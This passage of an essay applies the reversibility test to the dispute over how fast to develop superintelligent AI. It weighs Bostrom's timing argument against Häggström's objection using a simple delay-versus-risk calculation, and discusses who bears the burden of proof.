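Both sides of the dispute over how quickly to develop frontier AI, the most capable general systems, fear an irreversible loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop AI far more capable than people, from the point of view of those now alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without such AI, nearly everyone now living will be dead within about a century, and anyone who dies during a delay permanently loses the chance of a much longer life. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

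The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström calls this kind of advocacy abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Many supporters of a slower pace share his fear of a catastrophe that would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

A calculation much simpler than Bostrom's shows what they would have to disagree about. Just over 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that a superintelligent system built today would kill everyone with probability $P$ and would otherwise prevent all these deaths, and that a year of further safety work would reduce the probability to $P'$. If only people now alive count, and we ignore the extra year of ordinary life they would get, the delay is worthwhile when

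$$(1-0.0075)(1-P') > 1-P$$

If $P$ is 20%, work done during a 90-day pause would have to bring the risk below 19.85%, during a one-year delay below about 19.4%, and during a ten-year delay below 13.7%. Someone who thinks safety research is making good progress could accept all of Bostrom's values and still want to wait.

A year's delay would harm the old and the ill most, and the people deciding on it might not be old or ill themselves. A frail person with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept the delay only if it would cut the risk from 20% to about 11%. For a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.05% chance of dying, a cut to 19.96% would be enough. This fits Bostrom's finding that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours moving sooner.

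The result also depends heavily on leaving out future generations. If 99 people would live in future for each person alive now, and all count equally, a one-year delay that reduces the risk from 20% to 19.994% is worthwhile. In an introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online, Bostrom emphasises that the paper omits other important factors and doesn't settle which timeline would be best overall. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides about her own operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide for everyone, including people who would prefer an ordinary life to the gamble.

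The verdict version of the reversibility test is useless here because it would rule out both courses. The burden version is of little more use. A supporter of a pause can demand that the companies justify a risk of extinction, and Bostrom can demand that the supporter justify the delay to people who are dying. To decide who has the heavier burden, a judge would need to know how fast the risk is falling and whether future people count, and would then hardly need a rule about the burden of proof. The rule remains useful only where nearly all the permanent losses are on one side, and the burden should then fall on that side, even if it is the side that wants no change.

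The attention version survives this charge as long as people also use it to watch for the harms of waiting. A watch list that covered only what AI might destroy would bring back the bias towards the status quo. For frontier AI, the list should include how quickly safety research is reducing the risk, how many people are dying of conditions that AI could plausibly help to cure, and whether those who impose a pause could lift it again. Bostrom and Häggström could both use such a list, though it would not always narrow their disagreement. If a year of research reduced the risk from 20% to 19.9%, someone who counted only the living would have reason to stop waiting, while someone who counted later generations would have reason to wait another year.
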